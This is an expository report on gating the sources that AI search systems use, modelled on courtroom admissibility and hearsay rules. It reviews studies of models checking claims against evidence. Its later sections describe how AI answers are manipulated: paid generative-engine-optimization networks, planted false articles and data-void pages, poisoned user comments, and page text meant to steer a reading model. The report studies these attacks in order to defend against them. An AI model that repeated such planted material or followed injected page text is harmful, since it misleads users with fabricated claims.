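Tracing comes before the test of method to save work. If ten stories report one trial, the gatekeeper only has to examine the trial once.

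### One question and five pages

Suppose someone asks whether tart cherry juice helps people sleep. The search finds five pages, all invented for this example:

- a journal report of a randomized trial in which 80 people over 65 with insomnia drank cherry juice or a similar-tasting drink for two weeks, and the juice group slept 25 minutes longer on average
- the university's press release, "Cherry juice beats insomnia", which leaves out the participants' ages
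- a news story that reprints most of the release
- a second news story that rewrites the release and adds a dietitian's remark that the juice is "perfectly safe every night"
- a blog post by a woman who started drinking the juice and now sleeps an hour longer

The gatekeeper's draft contains three claims: that the juice helps older people with insomnia sleep longer, that it does the same for adults in general, and that it is safe to drink every night for years.

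All five pages pass the provenance test because each comes from the site it appears to come from. Tracing then shows that the release and both news stories got their results from the trial. Software that looks for shared wording might miss the second story's link to the release, but the story's figures and its quotation from the lead researcher match those in the release. The trial passes the test of method because it had a comparison group and the researchers registered sleep time as the main outcome before they began.

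| Page | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | Admitted on older people with insomnia, excluded on the other two claims | Nobody younger took part, and two weeks is too short to show long-term safety |
| Press release | Limited purpose: what the university announced | Repeats the trial and omits the ages |
| First news story | Excluded | Copies the release |
| Second news story | Limited purpose: what the dietitian said | The dietitian gives no evidence, and the rest comes from the release |
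| Blog post | Limited purpose: one person's experience | No comparison, and many other things could explain the change |

The system could then answer that, in one trial of 80 people over 65 with insomnia, those who drank cherry juice slept about 25 minutes longer. It could add that it found no adequate evidence on younger adults or long-term safety. A system without the check would have five pages in favor of the juice and none against, and might well tell a 30-year-old that it works.

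If the trial report is behind a paywall, the admissibility check can't assess the method. The system could still report that a university press release describes the trial, and add that it could not access the study itself. This is more useful than leaving the trial out, and it doesn't present the result as established.

### Admission for a limited purpose

Limited admission keeps useful pages that a yes-or-no rule would discard. It works well for questions about what a company promised, what a politician said or what patients complain about.

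A limit can also depend on dates. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (Ishihara, Keyaki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for medical lawsuits that would use only sources that the relevant experts have critically examined. The system should use medical knowledge from the time of treatment if the issue is whether a doctor was negligent, and the latest knowledge available at the close of hearings if the issue is whether the treatment caused the harm. A 2015 guideline could therefore be admissible on what a doctor should have known in 2015 but inadmissible on what is true today. The paper cites an estimate by Shigeto Yonemura, a doctor and professor of medical law, that about a fifth of authoritative medical material goes out of date within five years. The team has not yet tested the design.

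A court relies on jurors to observe such a limit, but a retrieval system can enforce it by restricting the text it passes to the answering model. The model would receive only one sentence in place of the press release: "The university's press release has the headline 'Cherry juice beats insomnia'."

The model might still treat that sentence as evidence that the juice works. A designer can test this by asking the model how probable it is that the juice works, once with the sentence in the prompt and once without it. If the trial is already in the prompt, the probability should hardly change. Step 9 should also catch an answer that drops the attribution and states the headline as fact.

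### How well models apply the hearsay test

The gatekeeper must distinguish, as the hearsay rule does, between using a statement to prove that it is true and using it to prove something else if it is to admit a page for a limited purpose. *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (2026), which turns the rule into formal logic that software can apply, gives an example of the second use. Arthur told Bill in English that he thought Mary had robbed the bank, and a party offers the statement to prove that Arthur knew English.

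The example comes from LegalBench, a set of 162 legal reasoning tests that Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023) assembled with legal professionals. In the hearsay test, a model answers yes or no to each of 94 short cases.

*Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 30 of the cases to improve a written explanation of the hearsay rule and the other 64 to test it. The table shows the percentage of those 64 cases that each model got right.

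| Model | No written rule | First version | First revision | Second revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.8 | 89.1 | 85.9 | 92.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.7 | 85.9 | 87.5 | 93.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.7 | 76.6 | 81.2 | 90.6 |

The first revision helped the models recognize ordinary hearsay but also led them to misclassify other statements as hearsay. In 14 of the cases, nobody was using the statement to prove its truth. Opus's accuracy on these fell from 93 to 50 percent, Haiku's from 93 to 57, and Kimi's from 79 to 29. Such a gatekeeper would exclude the press release entirely instead of admitting it for a limited purpose. The second revision explained the difference between a statement that matters as an act and one that matters as a report, and accuracy on these cases rose to 86 percent for Kimi and 100 percent for the other two. Anyone who changes a gatekeeper's rules should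 therefore rerun all the old test cases, including those it already got right.

The final scores are probably too high, because the first revision was partly a response to mistakes Opus had made on the same 64 cases. When Zha and colleagues had a language model revise the rule, average accuracy across a different set of three models fell from 74.9 to 72.7 percent.

Weaker models' answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *FramingQA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) put each of the 94 hearsay cases to nine open models in about 60 ways, including negated ones. Across these and other legal, medical and financial questions, the models got only 52 to 61 percent of the yes-or-no questions right, where guessing would get 50, and no model answered every version of any case correctly. Getting every version right is a very strict test, since a model that was right 98 percent of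 the time, with independent errors, would pass it in only about 30 percent of cases. The models had at most 70 billion parameters and had to answer without reasoning first, so the strongest current models may do much better. A cautious gatekeeper could ask both "Is this hearsay?" and "Is this not hearsay?" and record an unknown if the answers conflict.

Claude Fable 5 had the top overall score on LegalBench, 88.56 percent, when Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) leaderboard was updated on October 13. That average doesn't show how well the model handles hearsay. The benchmark has also been public for years, and Guha and colleagues warned in 2023 that some of its tasks might be in models' training data. A designer should test the gatekeeper on real web pages, which are longer than these cases and often contain several statements with different origins.

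### Why the gatekeeper should be separate

If the same model reads a blog post, decides to exclude it and then writes the answer, the post is still in its prompt, and telling the model to forget it may not work. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a model grading answers drifted toward an earlier score it had seen, even after being told to disregard it.

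*Pool-Gated Retrieval* (2026) describes a gate that solves part of this problem. A model searches a collection of documents, commits each passage it approves along with a written reason, and records a "knowledge gap" for anything it can't find. A separate step writes the answer using only the committed passages and the recorded gaps. GPT-5.2 does both jobs by default, which is reasonable as long as the rejected passages stay out of the prompt for the writing step.

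The gatekeeper can still be fooled, for instance by text planted on a page to steer any model that reads it. The designer can limit the damage by letting the gatekeeper pass on only a ruling from a fixed list, a reason code and a short quotation that software has matched against the page. A bad page may still be admitted, but it can add its own text to the answering model's instructions only through that quotation.

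### The Tribunal study

In November 2026, Pavlíček and colleagues compared a courtlike procedure, which they call a Tribunal, with simpler ways to check a claim against the same evidence. A hearing works as follows:

1. A model acting as advocate reads the evidence and proposes findings for or against the claim, each with a quotation. A second call, the challenger, looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications.
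2. Software checks that every quotation appears in the evidence.
3. An auditor reads each quotation without knowing which side proposed it or what it is supposed to show, and decides whether it supports or contradicts the claim.
4. Software admits a finding if the auditor's reading matches the proposer's and no other rule blocks it. It then works out the verdict, or abstains if the admitted findings don't allow one.

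The test used 300 real claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset. The right answer was "supported" for 105, "refuted" for 105, "not enough information" for 45 and "conflicting evidence" for 45. Most claims came with eight short passages. Some were relevant answers written by the dataset's annotators, and the rest were written for other claims. No procedure could search for more passages.

In the table, a verdict is any answer except "not enough information", and abstentions by the Tribunal count as "not enough information". The small model has about 9 billion parameters and the larger one 27 billion.

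| Procedure | Correct of 300 | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small judge | 186 | 153 | 50 | 3,754 | 46 |
| One larger judge | 156 | 118 | 28 | 3,824 | 123 |
| Five votes by the small judge | 196 | 163 | 49 | 18,678 | 192 |
| Tribunal of the small model | 164 | 130 | 36 | 17,244 | 111 |

With five other combinations of models in its roles, the Tribunal got 153 to 164 claims right. It abstained on almost half the claims in every version. The small-model Tribunal abstained on 132, and the single small judge was right about 63 of those. When the Tribunal reached a verdict, it was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the judge. The scoring slightly disadvantaged the Tribunal, because its rules almost never let it find that evidence conflicts, so it could get at most about 255 claims right.

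Some abstentions came from overly rigid rules. One claim was that tourism makes up 24 percent of Kenya's GDP. Three passages put the share between 8 and 11 percent, and three of the single judges correctly rejected the claim, but every version of the Tribunal abstained. In the version that Pavlíček and colleagues describe, both proposers quoted the figures and the auditor agreed with them, but the software blocked the finding because the claim didn't specify a period.

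The small-model Tribunal could still be worth using despite its lower score, since a wrong verdict may do more harm than no verdict. It gave 14 fewer wrong verdicts than the single small judge, but also 23 fewer right ones. It is the better choice of the two if a wrong verdict does more than 23/14, or about 1.6, times as much harm as a right one does good. But the larger judge gave even fewer wrong verdicts in a single reading, simply because it withheld a verdict more often. These differences are small for 300 claims, and the researchers had developed the judge's prompt with the small model, which may have favored that model.

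The Tribunal did better when paired with the small judge. Using the Tribunal's verdict whenever it reached one, and the small judge's answer otherwise, the pair got 195 claims right, about as many as the vote of five and at a similar cost.

Designers should choose a gatekeeper model by testing its decisions, and shouldn't assume that a bigger model or one from a different company will catch errors another model missed. In the study, hearings with the same auditor ended the same way on 85 to 95 percent of the claims, whichever models proposed the findings. Using an auditor from another company's model family didn't make the errors more independent. The larger Qwen model and Google's Gemma, each acting as a single judge, were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong answer on 115 of them.

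However, the Tribunal decides whether to admit findings, not sources. The passages carried no information about their origin, so it could not have excluded any for bad provenance, repetition or a poor method. The study mainly tests something closer to step 9, whether a quotation supports a claim, and the Tribunal can fail even at that. In a second experiment, Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant passages, and the small-model Tribunal still reached a verdict on 38 of the 300 claims. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The Tribunal rejected it on the basis of a genuine but irrelevant quotation from a passage that mentioned a prank website called React 365.

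### CLAIMGATE and other gates

Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues (2026) avoid most questions about sources in *CLAIMGATE* by choosing the sources in advance. Their system listens to a conversation, such as a traffic stop, and checks statements about the law. It searches only 5,742 official subsections of Florida and Texas law and 22 court-decision summaries that the researchers wrote. With this allowlist, the researchers decide admissibility once for the whole collection, before anyone asks a question.

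For each claim, CLAIMGATE retrieves five rules. A language model restates the claim in plain words, picks one rule or none, quotes the part of it that decides the matter, and records whether the claim and the rule are the same, different or unrelated. Software turns that record into a verdict of supported, contradicted or not covered. If no rule fits, the verdict is "not covered".

The system was right on 80.1 percent of 141 test claims. It made 5 serious errors, calling a true claim false or a false one true. The same model made 20 without the rules and 13 when it had the rules but gave the verdict directly. Most of those 13 came from misreading claims with words such as "can't" and "only". The drop from 13 to 5 may be due as much to restating the claim as to the software, since the two versions differed in both. Most of the system's other mistakes were needless abstentions, and about half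 of those happened because the search missed the right rule.

Forcha and colleagues then gave the system 280 passages on allergies from US health agencies and drug labels. They tested it on 148 claims about questions such as whether someone with an egg allergy can have a flu shot. It got 87.8 percent right and again made 5 serious errors, compared with 20 without the passages. The researchers wrote the claims themselves in both domains, so real conversations may be harder. The approach also works only where an authority has published the answer, which would rule out the cherry juice question.

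In the legal test, serious errors rose from 5 to 15 when the model saw only the 75 words that best matched the claim instead of the whole section. A definition or exception elsewhere in a law can reverse what a sentence seems to mean, so a gatekeeper should read the surrounding text before it accepts or rejects a chunk.

Other gates mainly check whether there is enough evidence. In *FAIR-RAG*, the model can write only after a check finds the evidence sufficient, and it must say so if the evidence turns out to be insufficient. *AdaGATE* (2026) looks for gaps in the evidence and tries to fill them, but it was sometimes too strict. On one question, it abstained when a less demanding system inferred the right answer from partial evidence.

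*Pool-Gated Retrieval* tested its gate on only one question, a comparison of the graduate employment rates of two invented colleges, one of which had no data. Both the gated system and ordinary RAG reported that the data was missing. The gated system also recorded what it had looked for, approved and failed to find. That record is valuable for an audit, but one question isn't enough to show that the gate improves answers.

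Software can also apply the final rule in place of a model. At a Chinese delivery company, Zha and colleagues turned expert rules about damage disputes into ordinary code, which decided 79.6 percent of 993 cases correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 got 69.8 percent with similar rules in its prompt. The comparison is rough because the code had extra rules from 22 days of use. Approving every dispute would have scored 74.6 percent, and the code did worse than Opus on a different set of cases. Code applies rules consistently, including bad ones, as the Kenya case shows.

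### When most of the pages are unsound

Suppose a designer builds a good check, which admits 90 percent of sound pages and only 20 percent of unsound ones. How far the user can trust an admitted page still depends on what the search found. Here is what happens to 1,000 pages:

| Unsound share of the search results | Sound pages admitted | Unsound pages admitted | Unsound share of admitted pages |
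|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 630 | 60 | 9% |
| 90% | 90 | 180 | 67% |

The check is the same in both rows. If *u* is the unsound share of the results, the unsound share of the admitted pages is

0.2*u* / (0.2*u* + 0.9(1 − *u*))

Passing the check multiplies the odds that a page is sound by the likelihood ratio, 0.90/0.20, or 4.5. In the first row, the odds start at 7 to 3 and end at 10.5 to 1. In the second, they start at 1 to 9 and end at only 1 to 2.

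The second row could describe a new supplement that few people other than its sellers have written about. An "admitted" label would be dangerous there, because two-thirds of the pages carrying it would be unsound. To cut that share to 9 percent while still admitting 90 percent of sound pages, a single check would have to admit fewer than 1 percent of unsound ones.

Three different checks with the original pass rates would also bring it down to 9 percent, but only if their errors were independent. They would then reject 27 percent of the sound pages. Independence is hard to get, since two models from different companies can make nearly the same mistakes, and a page may pass every check because it looks professional.

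An unusually low number of passing pages gives the system some warning that many of the pages it retrieved are unsound. With these pass rates, about 14 of 20 pages should pass when 30 percent are unsound, and about 5 when 90 percent are. If *p* is the share that passes, the estimated share of sound pages is (*p* − 0.2)/0.7. Twenty pages give only a rough estimate, and copies of one page will pass or fail together, so counting origins is better than counting pages. But if far fewer pass than usual, the system should ask for more evidence before it answers, or abstain.

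The designer also has to measure the two pass rates on a set of pages that experts have judged. The rates will probably differ by subject, so results for medicine may not hold for product reviews.

### Cost and delay

Checking 20 pages against four claims takes up to 80 rulings, some of which need a registry lookup or a second search. An earlier experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues suggests how much computation and time this could take. Their Tribunal, which worked from archived web pages and could search for more, used 12 to 13 model calls and about 100,000 tokens per claim, more than 20 times as many tokens as a single judge. It typically took seven to eight minutes, compared with less than 40 seconds for the judge. On each of two sets of 100 claims, it got three fewer right than the judge. It needed fewer than four calls on the short prepared passages, so most of the computation came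 from searching and from long pages.

A commercial service would be faster than the single machine in that study, but few people would wait even a minute for an answer about cherry juice. CLAIMGATE saves time by running its fastest tests first. Its test for whether speech contains a checkable claim takes about 3 milliseconds, and its search takes about 14. The language model takes 1.84 seconds and runs only if a claim has passed both. Feedback typically arrives 1.86 seconds after the system has collected a stretch of speech. A web gatekeeper could likewise remove exact copies and look up retractions before it calls a model. If 20 pages remained and each needed one 1.84-second call, the calls would take about 37 seconds one after another or about 2 seconds in parallel, for the same amount of computing.

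A system saves the most work by examining pages in advance. A page's publisher, origin and method don't depend on who is asking, so the system can examine them when it indexes the page and store the results with a hash of the text. When someone asks a question, it only has to decide whether the page fits the claim and for what purpose to admit it. If a thousand people ask about cherry juice, the system examines the trial once. It should re-examine a page when it changes, and check for retractions more often, because a paper may be retracted without any change to the page's text.

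A page published an hour ago will have no stored test results. For breaking news, the system can run the quick tests, attribute each statement to its source, and run the slower tests afterward. It can also reserve the full check for questions where a wrong answer could do serious harm.

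## Sources written to pass the check

Publishers can learn what an admissibility check requires. If an AI search system excludes health pages that don't describe a method, a shop that sells magnesium can add a paragraph about "a controlled study of 120 customers", whether or not the study took place.

Suppose that 80 percent of sound pages describe a method, compared with 20 percent of unsound ones. A description then has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.20, or 4. If unsound publishers learn of the check and start describing a method on 75 percent of their pages, the ratio falls to 0.80/0.75, or about 1.07. The check then barely helps to distinguish sound pages from unsound ones, even though the sound pages haven't changed.

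Some signs of reliability are harder to fake than others. Bylines, dates, statistics and references are all easy to invent, but a publisher has to plan ahead to get a trial registration or an archived copy.

### Writing pages for AI systems

Many publishers already write pages to attract citations from AI systems, a practice known as generative engine optimization (GEO). It is unclear how well the techniques work. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which most of them were useless or harmful, while ordinary search engine optimization still worked. According to *Scoring Without the Engine* (2026), published estimates of the GEO techniques' effects no longer hold for current systems.

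*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) compares 229 pages that ChatGPT cited with 9,358 that it retrieved but did not cite. Pages with accurate technical terms had about 1.7 times the odds of being cited, and pages with statistics or references had about 1.2 times the odds. Clear provenance, such as a named author and a date, did not help, and ChatGPT was slightly less likely to retrieve pages that had it. Publishers therefore have little reason to fake provenance for ChatGPT today, but an admissibility check that required provenance would give them one.

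*Beyond the Vacuum* (2026), which presents a GEO method, warns that people could misuse such techniques to fabricate citations. *GEO-Flag* (2026) points out that researchers have paid much less attention to detecting optimized pages than to producing them.

Some companies sell GEO as a service. For *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a Chinese vendor and traced the accounts that published them. They found a network of 1,985 accounts with an estimated 466,357 promotional articles on three platforms. Many accounts posed as news outlets or experts, but the median account on Bilibili, the main platform in the study, had nine followers. The articles depended on search engines and AI assistants to find them.

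The researchers then asked nine AI assistants questions that buyers ask. Between 4.5 and 20 percent of the pages the assistants cited came from the network. The higher figure counts every page that names one of the network's clients, including genuine news coverage. The assistants named the clients in 52 percent of answers, compared with 68 percent for leading brands in the same categories. The articles clearly reach the assistants, but they may not help the clients much, since clients that had published more were no more likely to appear.

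The network's articles also changed after publicity. In March 2026, a national consumer-rights broadcast in China showed how a GEO service had made major assistants recommend a fictitious product, and used ranked lists as its example. On the network's main Bilibili accounts, the share of articles with a ranking in the title fell from 50 percent in December 2025 to 18 percent in September 2026. One bicycle brand's campaign changed formats within days that September. Of its 80 new articles, 71 dropped the ranking format, and many of these were disguised as corrections of misleading rankings before giving the brand's "real" position. The timing does not prove that the publicity caused these changes, since clients may have wanted something different. But by September, a filter for ranked lists would have missed most of the network's articles.

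*Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) simulated a five-round contest in which a program rewrote shopping pages to attract citations and the AI system responded with a warning in its prompt about manipulated pages. The warning soon lost most of its effect, and the pages got worse as the program added unsupported claims.

### An invented concept on ten platforms

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether ordinary people could get false material into AI answers. In March 2026, they asked 10 AI search platforms 120 questions and collected 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains. The top 20 domains accounted for 20.5 percent of DeepSeek's citations and 70.8 percent of those from Wenxin, Baidu's assistant.

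The researchers then tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing sites connected with frequently cited domains. Fifteen had low or medium barriers to both, and 18 either reviewed new posts within minutes or showed no sign of reviewing them. An AI platform that treats such a site as reliable is in effect relying on anyone who opens an account there.

Next, the researchers used nine sites to post articles claiming that the "Cactus Gravity Protocol" reduced a problem in spacecraft fuel tanks by 94.7 percent. The articles attributed this figure to a white paper from a nonexistent institute. Within seven days, 8 of the 10 platforms had cited the articles. The researchers also planted claims about an invented keyboard and a real debate.

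| Topic | Platforms that cited a planted article | Responses that cited one | Responses that repeated a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cactus Gravity Protocol | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Whether AI will replace junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

The percentages count only responses from the day a platform first cited an article on that topic. Across all 1,004 responses in the week, 17.5 percent cited a planted article and 7.5 percent repeated a planted detail. The programming debate had the lowest rates, perhaps because real articles competed with the planted ones. But the planted articles about the keyboard had no such competition and still reached only three platforms, so competition can't be the whole explanation.

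To test whether the result held for everyday subjects, the researchers invented ten more topics, including a snack shop, a toy and a television show, and published three posts on each. They asked all ten platforms about them every day for a week. Nine of the ten topics got at least one citation. The exception was a storage box, whose name the platforms seem to have misread. Of the 2,100 responses, 32.4 percent cited a planted post and 28.8 percent repeated a planted detail. DeepSeek cited none of the planted posts.

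In all five matched comparisons, an article on a frequently cited site appeared in AI answers before its counterpart on a rarely cited one. The most successful of the rarely cited sites needed 20 posts to appear at all, and 40 posts on an independent blog received no citations within a week.

Liu and colleagues also paid a GEO vendor $14 to publicize an invented research topic. The vendor published 13 posts within 28 minutes, and an hour later ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, was citing one of them and repeating its invented details. This single purchase shows that the service can work, but not how often it does.

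### One planted page in a data void

A data void is a search topic on which little or no reliable material exists. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described how people exploit these voids in ordinary search engines, where the first person to publish on an empty topic is easy to find. AI search can make this worse because a fluent answer based on three obscure blogs may not look suspicious, even though a results page listing the same blogs would.

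Guerra and colleagues created 56 data voids of the five kinds that Golebiewski and boyd identified:

- breaking news, such as a claim that the small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were all painted red
- a new term, such as "algorithmic sanctuary zones"
- an old term with a new meaning, such as "heart balm actions", once a type of lawsuit over broken engagements
- an unfamiliar name for something familiar, such as "dual proof login shielding" for two-factor authentication
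- a loaded question, such as why governments are using 5G towers to push people into rural areas

They published one page on each topic and, 25 days later, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about it in neutral, excited and skeptical tones. The planted page appeared in 31 percent of the 504 responses. The model cited the page in nearly all of these. In a few, it repeated the page's content without a citation or only listed the page as a source.

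| Where the page was | Topics | Responses in which it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| An established domain | 20 | 56% |
| A new domain, which the researchers had submitted to Google | 21 | 29% |
| A new domain, which they had not submitted | 15 | 0% |

The odds of success were highest for breaking news and lowest for loaded questions, possibly because the models answer loaded questions more cautiously. Adding statistics, references and similar features to the page had no detectable effect. These features had helped in the comparison of ChatGPT's citations, but in a data void a page has hardly any competition.

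Skeptical users were only slightly less likely to be shown the planted page. It appeared in 28 percent of responses to skeptical questions, compared with 31 percent for neutral ones and 34 percent for excited ones.

Of the 149 responses that cited or used a planted page, 26.8 percent included a warning, for instance that no other source confirmed the claim. The rate was 41 percent for skeptical questions and 16 percent for neutral ones. A model that cites a dubious page and warns the reader has done roughly what it should, so the 31 percent figure somewhat overstates the problem. The models cited or used the planted page without a warning in 109 of the 504 responses, or about 22 percent. These models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may be more careful.

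### Which test would have caught the pages

Nobody has run a full admissibility check on these pages, but the researchers report enough to judge how each test would probably have done.

**Provenance.** The Cactus Gravity articles were real posts on their sites, so they would pass a test that checked only for that. If the system treated them as reports of an institute's white paper, it would have to look for the institute and would not find it, so the articles would fail. The airshow page would fail in the same way because it relied on a study by an invented professor.

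**Independence.** The Cactus Gravity articles were on nine domains, so a rule requiring two domains would have let them through. A rule requiring two origins would have stopped them if the system had noticed that they all relied on the same missing white paper. The data-void pages would fail either rule, since each topic had only one page. Paid networks are harder to catch. Tang and colleagues found that 188 accounts had published 1,185 articles naming the bicycle brand, under 716 different titles. The articles' wording might make them look independent, but the accounts' habit of promoting the same client in the same weeks shows that they are connected.

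Checking a source's method works well on scientific claims. A system that tried to read the white paper or the professor's study would find nothing to assess. But the check does not apply to opening hours, such as those of the soy milk stall among the ten everyday topics.

Requiring two independent origins before answering would have excluded nearly all the planted pages, including the one about the soy milk stall. It would also have excluded the only post about a real stall that opened last week. In that case, the system could give the opening hours and note that they come from a single post, since the worst result of an error is a wasted trip. It should decline to answer if a claim about a supplement or an investment has only one origin.

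The minimum is the most useful of the four in a data void, where nearly every page may be unsound and even a good check would let through more bad pages than good ones. It also needs the least understanding of the subject. But it relies on the independence test to count origins correctly, and someone could fool that test by inventing two institutes instead of one.

All four tests can also miss a lie on an otherwise sound page. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) simulated adding a short comment to pages that AI research agents already used, such as popular Reddit threads. When the search returned the altered text, 38 to 51 percent of the agents' reports mentioned what the comment promoted. A ten-year-old thread may contain an hour-old comment, so a system has to test each comment's provenance separately. Excluding all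 user-written content stopped the attack but made the reports worse, and simple methods of spotting unusual text were unreliable.

### What keeps witnesses honest

Courts do not rely on admissibility rules alone to deal with liars. Four other safeguards apply to a witness in a US federal trial:

- an oath or affirmation to tell the truth, which Rule 603 requires
- the threat of punishment for perjury, which can mean up to five years in prison
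- an opponent who stands to lose if the jury believes a lie, and who has usually had months to investigate
- cross-examination, in which that opponent's lawyer asks questions the witness did not choose

These safeguards depend on one another. The threat of punishment means little if nobody discovers the lie, and the opponent has the best reason to look for it. Judges can also admit doubtful evidence because they expect the other side to attack it, as the Supreme Court recommended in *Daubert*.

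Web pages are not written under oath, and their authors may be impossible to identify. There are some legal penalties. China's Advertising Law, for example, requires advertisements to be identifiable as such, and the country's internet regulator has begun a campaign that covers malicious GEO. But losing an account is a mild punishment for people who treat accounts as disposable. In the network that Tang and colleagues studied, 56 percent of the main Bilibili accounts that joined in 2025 had published no promotional articles in the last 60 days of the study.

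### Substitutes for an opponent and an oath

A designer can assign a second model to object to each source, as Pavlíček and colleagues did with the challenger in their Tribunal. As in cross-examination, that model could look for details a liar may not have prepared, such as the institute's staff, address or earlier publications. In a data void, finding none of these would be a good reason to object.

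However, the model lacks the knowledge of the case that a real opponent often has. The roommate in the shooting case knows whether he owned a gun. On the web, the closest substitute is a record left by someone who investigated. When Tang and colleagues asked the assistants whether a stock-advisory firm in the network was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned that a regulator had penalized it, although the network also publishes articles that defend its clients. A system could also let competitors, consumer groups and researchers submit objections. They would have a motive to find false claims, but competitors would also have a motive to attack true ones, so the system would have to require evidence from them too.

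Search companies can penalize domains. Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* that Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers. A domain penalty could deter a shop that has spent years building up its own website. It works badly on a shared platform, where penalizing the whole domain would punish thousands of honest writers, while the liar would lose one free account. Penalizing accounts is more precise, but the rule that Tang and colleagues used to identify the network was wrong about roughly 1 in 13 of the accounts it selected in a test. If the system instead penalized the brand an article promotes, a competitor could publish obvious spam in that brand's name.

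Penalties have another limit, which Xu and colleagues derive from a simple model. A page's chance of a citation rises with

*b* × quality − *a* × signs of manipulation

where *b* is the weight the system gives to quality and *a* is the size of the penalty. The more often high quality and signs of manipulation occur together, the smaller the best penalty becomes, and beyond a certain point it is zero. For instance, if both the best and the worst pages are full of statistics and references, a penalty for such pages mostly hurts the good ones.

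A waiting period would keep new pages out until they reached a certain age. Liu and colleagues suggest a milder version, giving less weight to recent user posts, but have not tested it. A week's wait would have blocked the citations in their main experiment for only that week, unless somebody had used the time to investigate or remove the posts. The data-void pages were already 25 days old when the models cited them. People can also prepare in advance, and the network in *GEOHunter* included 69 accounts that had been silent for at least a year before posting again. The rule would do the most harm to breaking news, where the first honest reports are as new as the false ones.

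Warnings are easy to add and don't exclude any sources. The answering model currently decides when to give one, which doesn't work well, since it produced warnings for only about a quarter of the planted material. Software could instead add a warning automatically whenever a claim has a single known origin. A specific warning, such as "only one website mentions this supplement", is more useful to readers than a general notice that AI makes mistakes. Still, people tend to stop noticing warnings they see often, so for serious questions the system should decline to answer.

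### Raising the cost of deception

None of these substitutes would stop a determined liar, but a check can be worth having without doing so. A forger with enough money and patience can also deceive a court. Most people who write misleading pages want to make money, and they will stop if it no longer pays. Deception is profitable when

gain × chance of success > cost + chance of being caught × penalty

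Suppose a shop would earn $100 if an AI system cited its false article, a GEO vendor charges $14, and there is no penalty. If the article has a 50 percent chance of being cited, the expected revenue is $50, well above the fee. If a check reduces that chance to 10 percent, the expected revenue falls to $10 and the shop should expect to lose money. The check would therefore deter this shop even though the check fails one time in ten.

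The data-void experiment gives this reply some support, because it shows that search engines already stop the easiest deceptions. Pages on new domains that the researchers had not submitted to Google never appeared in an answer, while pages on an established domain, which is harder to get, appeared more than half the time.

But if people trust the answers more because the system checks its sources, a false article that gets through becomes more valuable. If the shop's gain doubles to $200, its expected gain at a 10 percent chance of success is $20, and the $14 purchase is profitable again. At the same odds, someone who could make $100,000 from a false stock tip would have an expected gain of $10,000. The system should therefore require more evidence on subjects where deception pays well, even if a false answer would do little harm to any one reader.

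A check also burdens honest publishers, so it should ask for things that are easy for them to provide but hard for liars to fake. A team that runs a real trial will normally have registered it before it began. A manufacturer that wants to invent a trial has to register it months in advance and may have to name a hospital or an ethics committee that can deny involvement. By contrast, a rule that every page must have ten references would burden an honest mechanic more than a GEO vendor, who can generate them in seconds.

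Xu and colleagues propose rewarding honesty as well as penalizing manipulation. Their system compares a rewritten page with its earlier version and gives credit for each checkable fact that the earlier version supports and the new one makes easier to find. On a combined measure of resistance to manipulation and usefulness, it scored 12.1 percentage points higher on average than the best alternative. The idea is good, but its fact check is weak because a false claim in the earlier version would also earn credit. Checking the facts against outside records would fix that where such records exist.

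## What exclusion loses and who decides

An admissibility check strict enough to stop paid and invented pages will also reject some true claims. The strictest check would admit only articles an editor has approved. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* compares an AI system with that restriction to one that could search the whole web.

### An archive and the open web in Iceland

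Iceland scheduled a referendum for August 29, 2026, on whether to resume talks about joining the European Union. Evrópuvefurinn, a University of Iceland website that answers the public's questions about the EU, was preparing to relaunch with an AI system. The site has had state funding, but its editors work independently of the government.

Researchers tested two versions of the system before the launch, both built on Google's Gemini models. The archive version could use only the site's own 670 or so articles, which experts had written between 2011 and 2013. The web version ran its own searches. Its prompt listed trusted domains to prefer and blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites to avoid.

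A language model wrote 287 questions based on the public debate, and each version answered all of them. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers, some by more than one student, for a total of 551 evaluations. The students scored each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria and separately flagged any cited source they considered unfit.

| | Archive | Web search |
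|---|---|---|
| Answers reviewed | 262 | 187 |
| Evaluations in which the answer addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Answers with at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |
| Reasons for the flags | 18 outdated | 87 untrustworthy, 23 irrelevant |
| Publishable with minor edits, among answers that addressed the question | 87% | 72% |

The two flag rates are not directly comparable, because reviewers could flag an archive article only as outdated. Editors had already vetted those articles, and nobody rechecked their judgment. The 35 percent rate for web search is informative by itself, but it is a share of answers. The share of citations flagged was about 10 percent.

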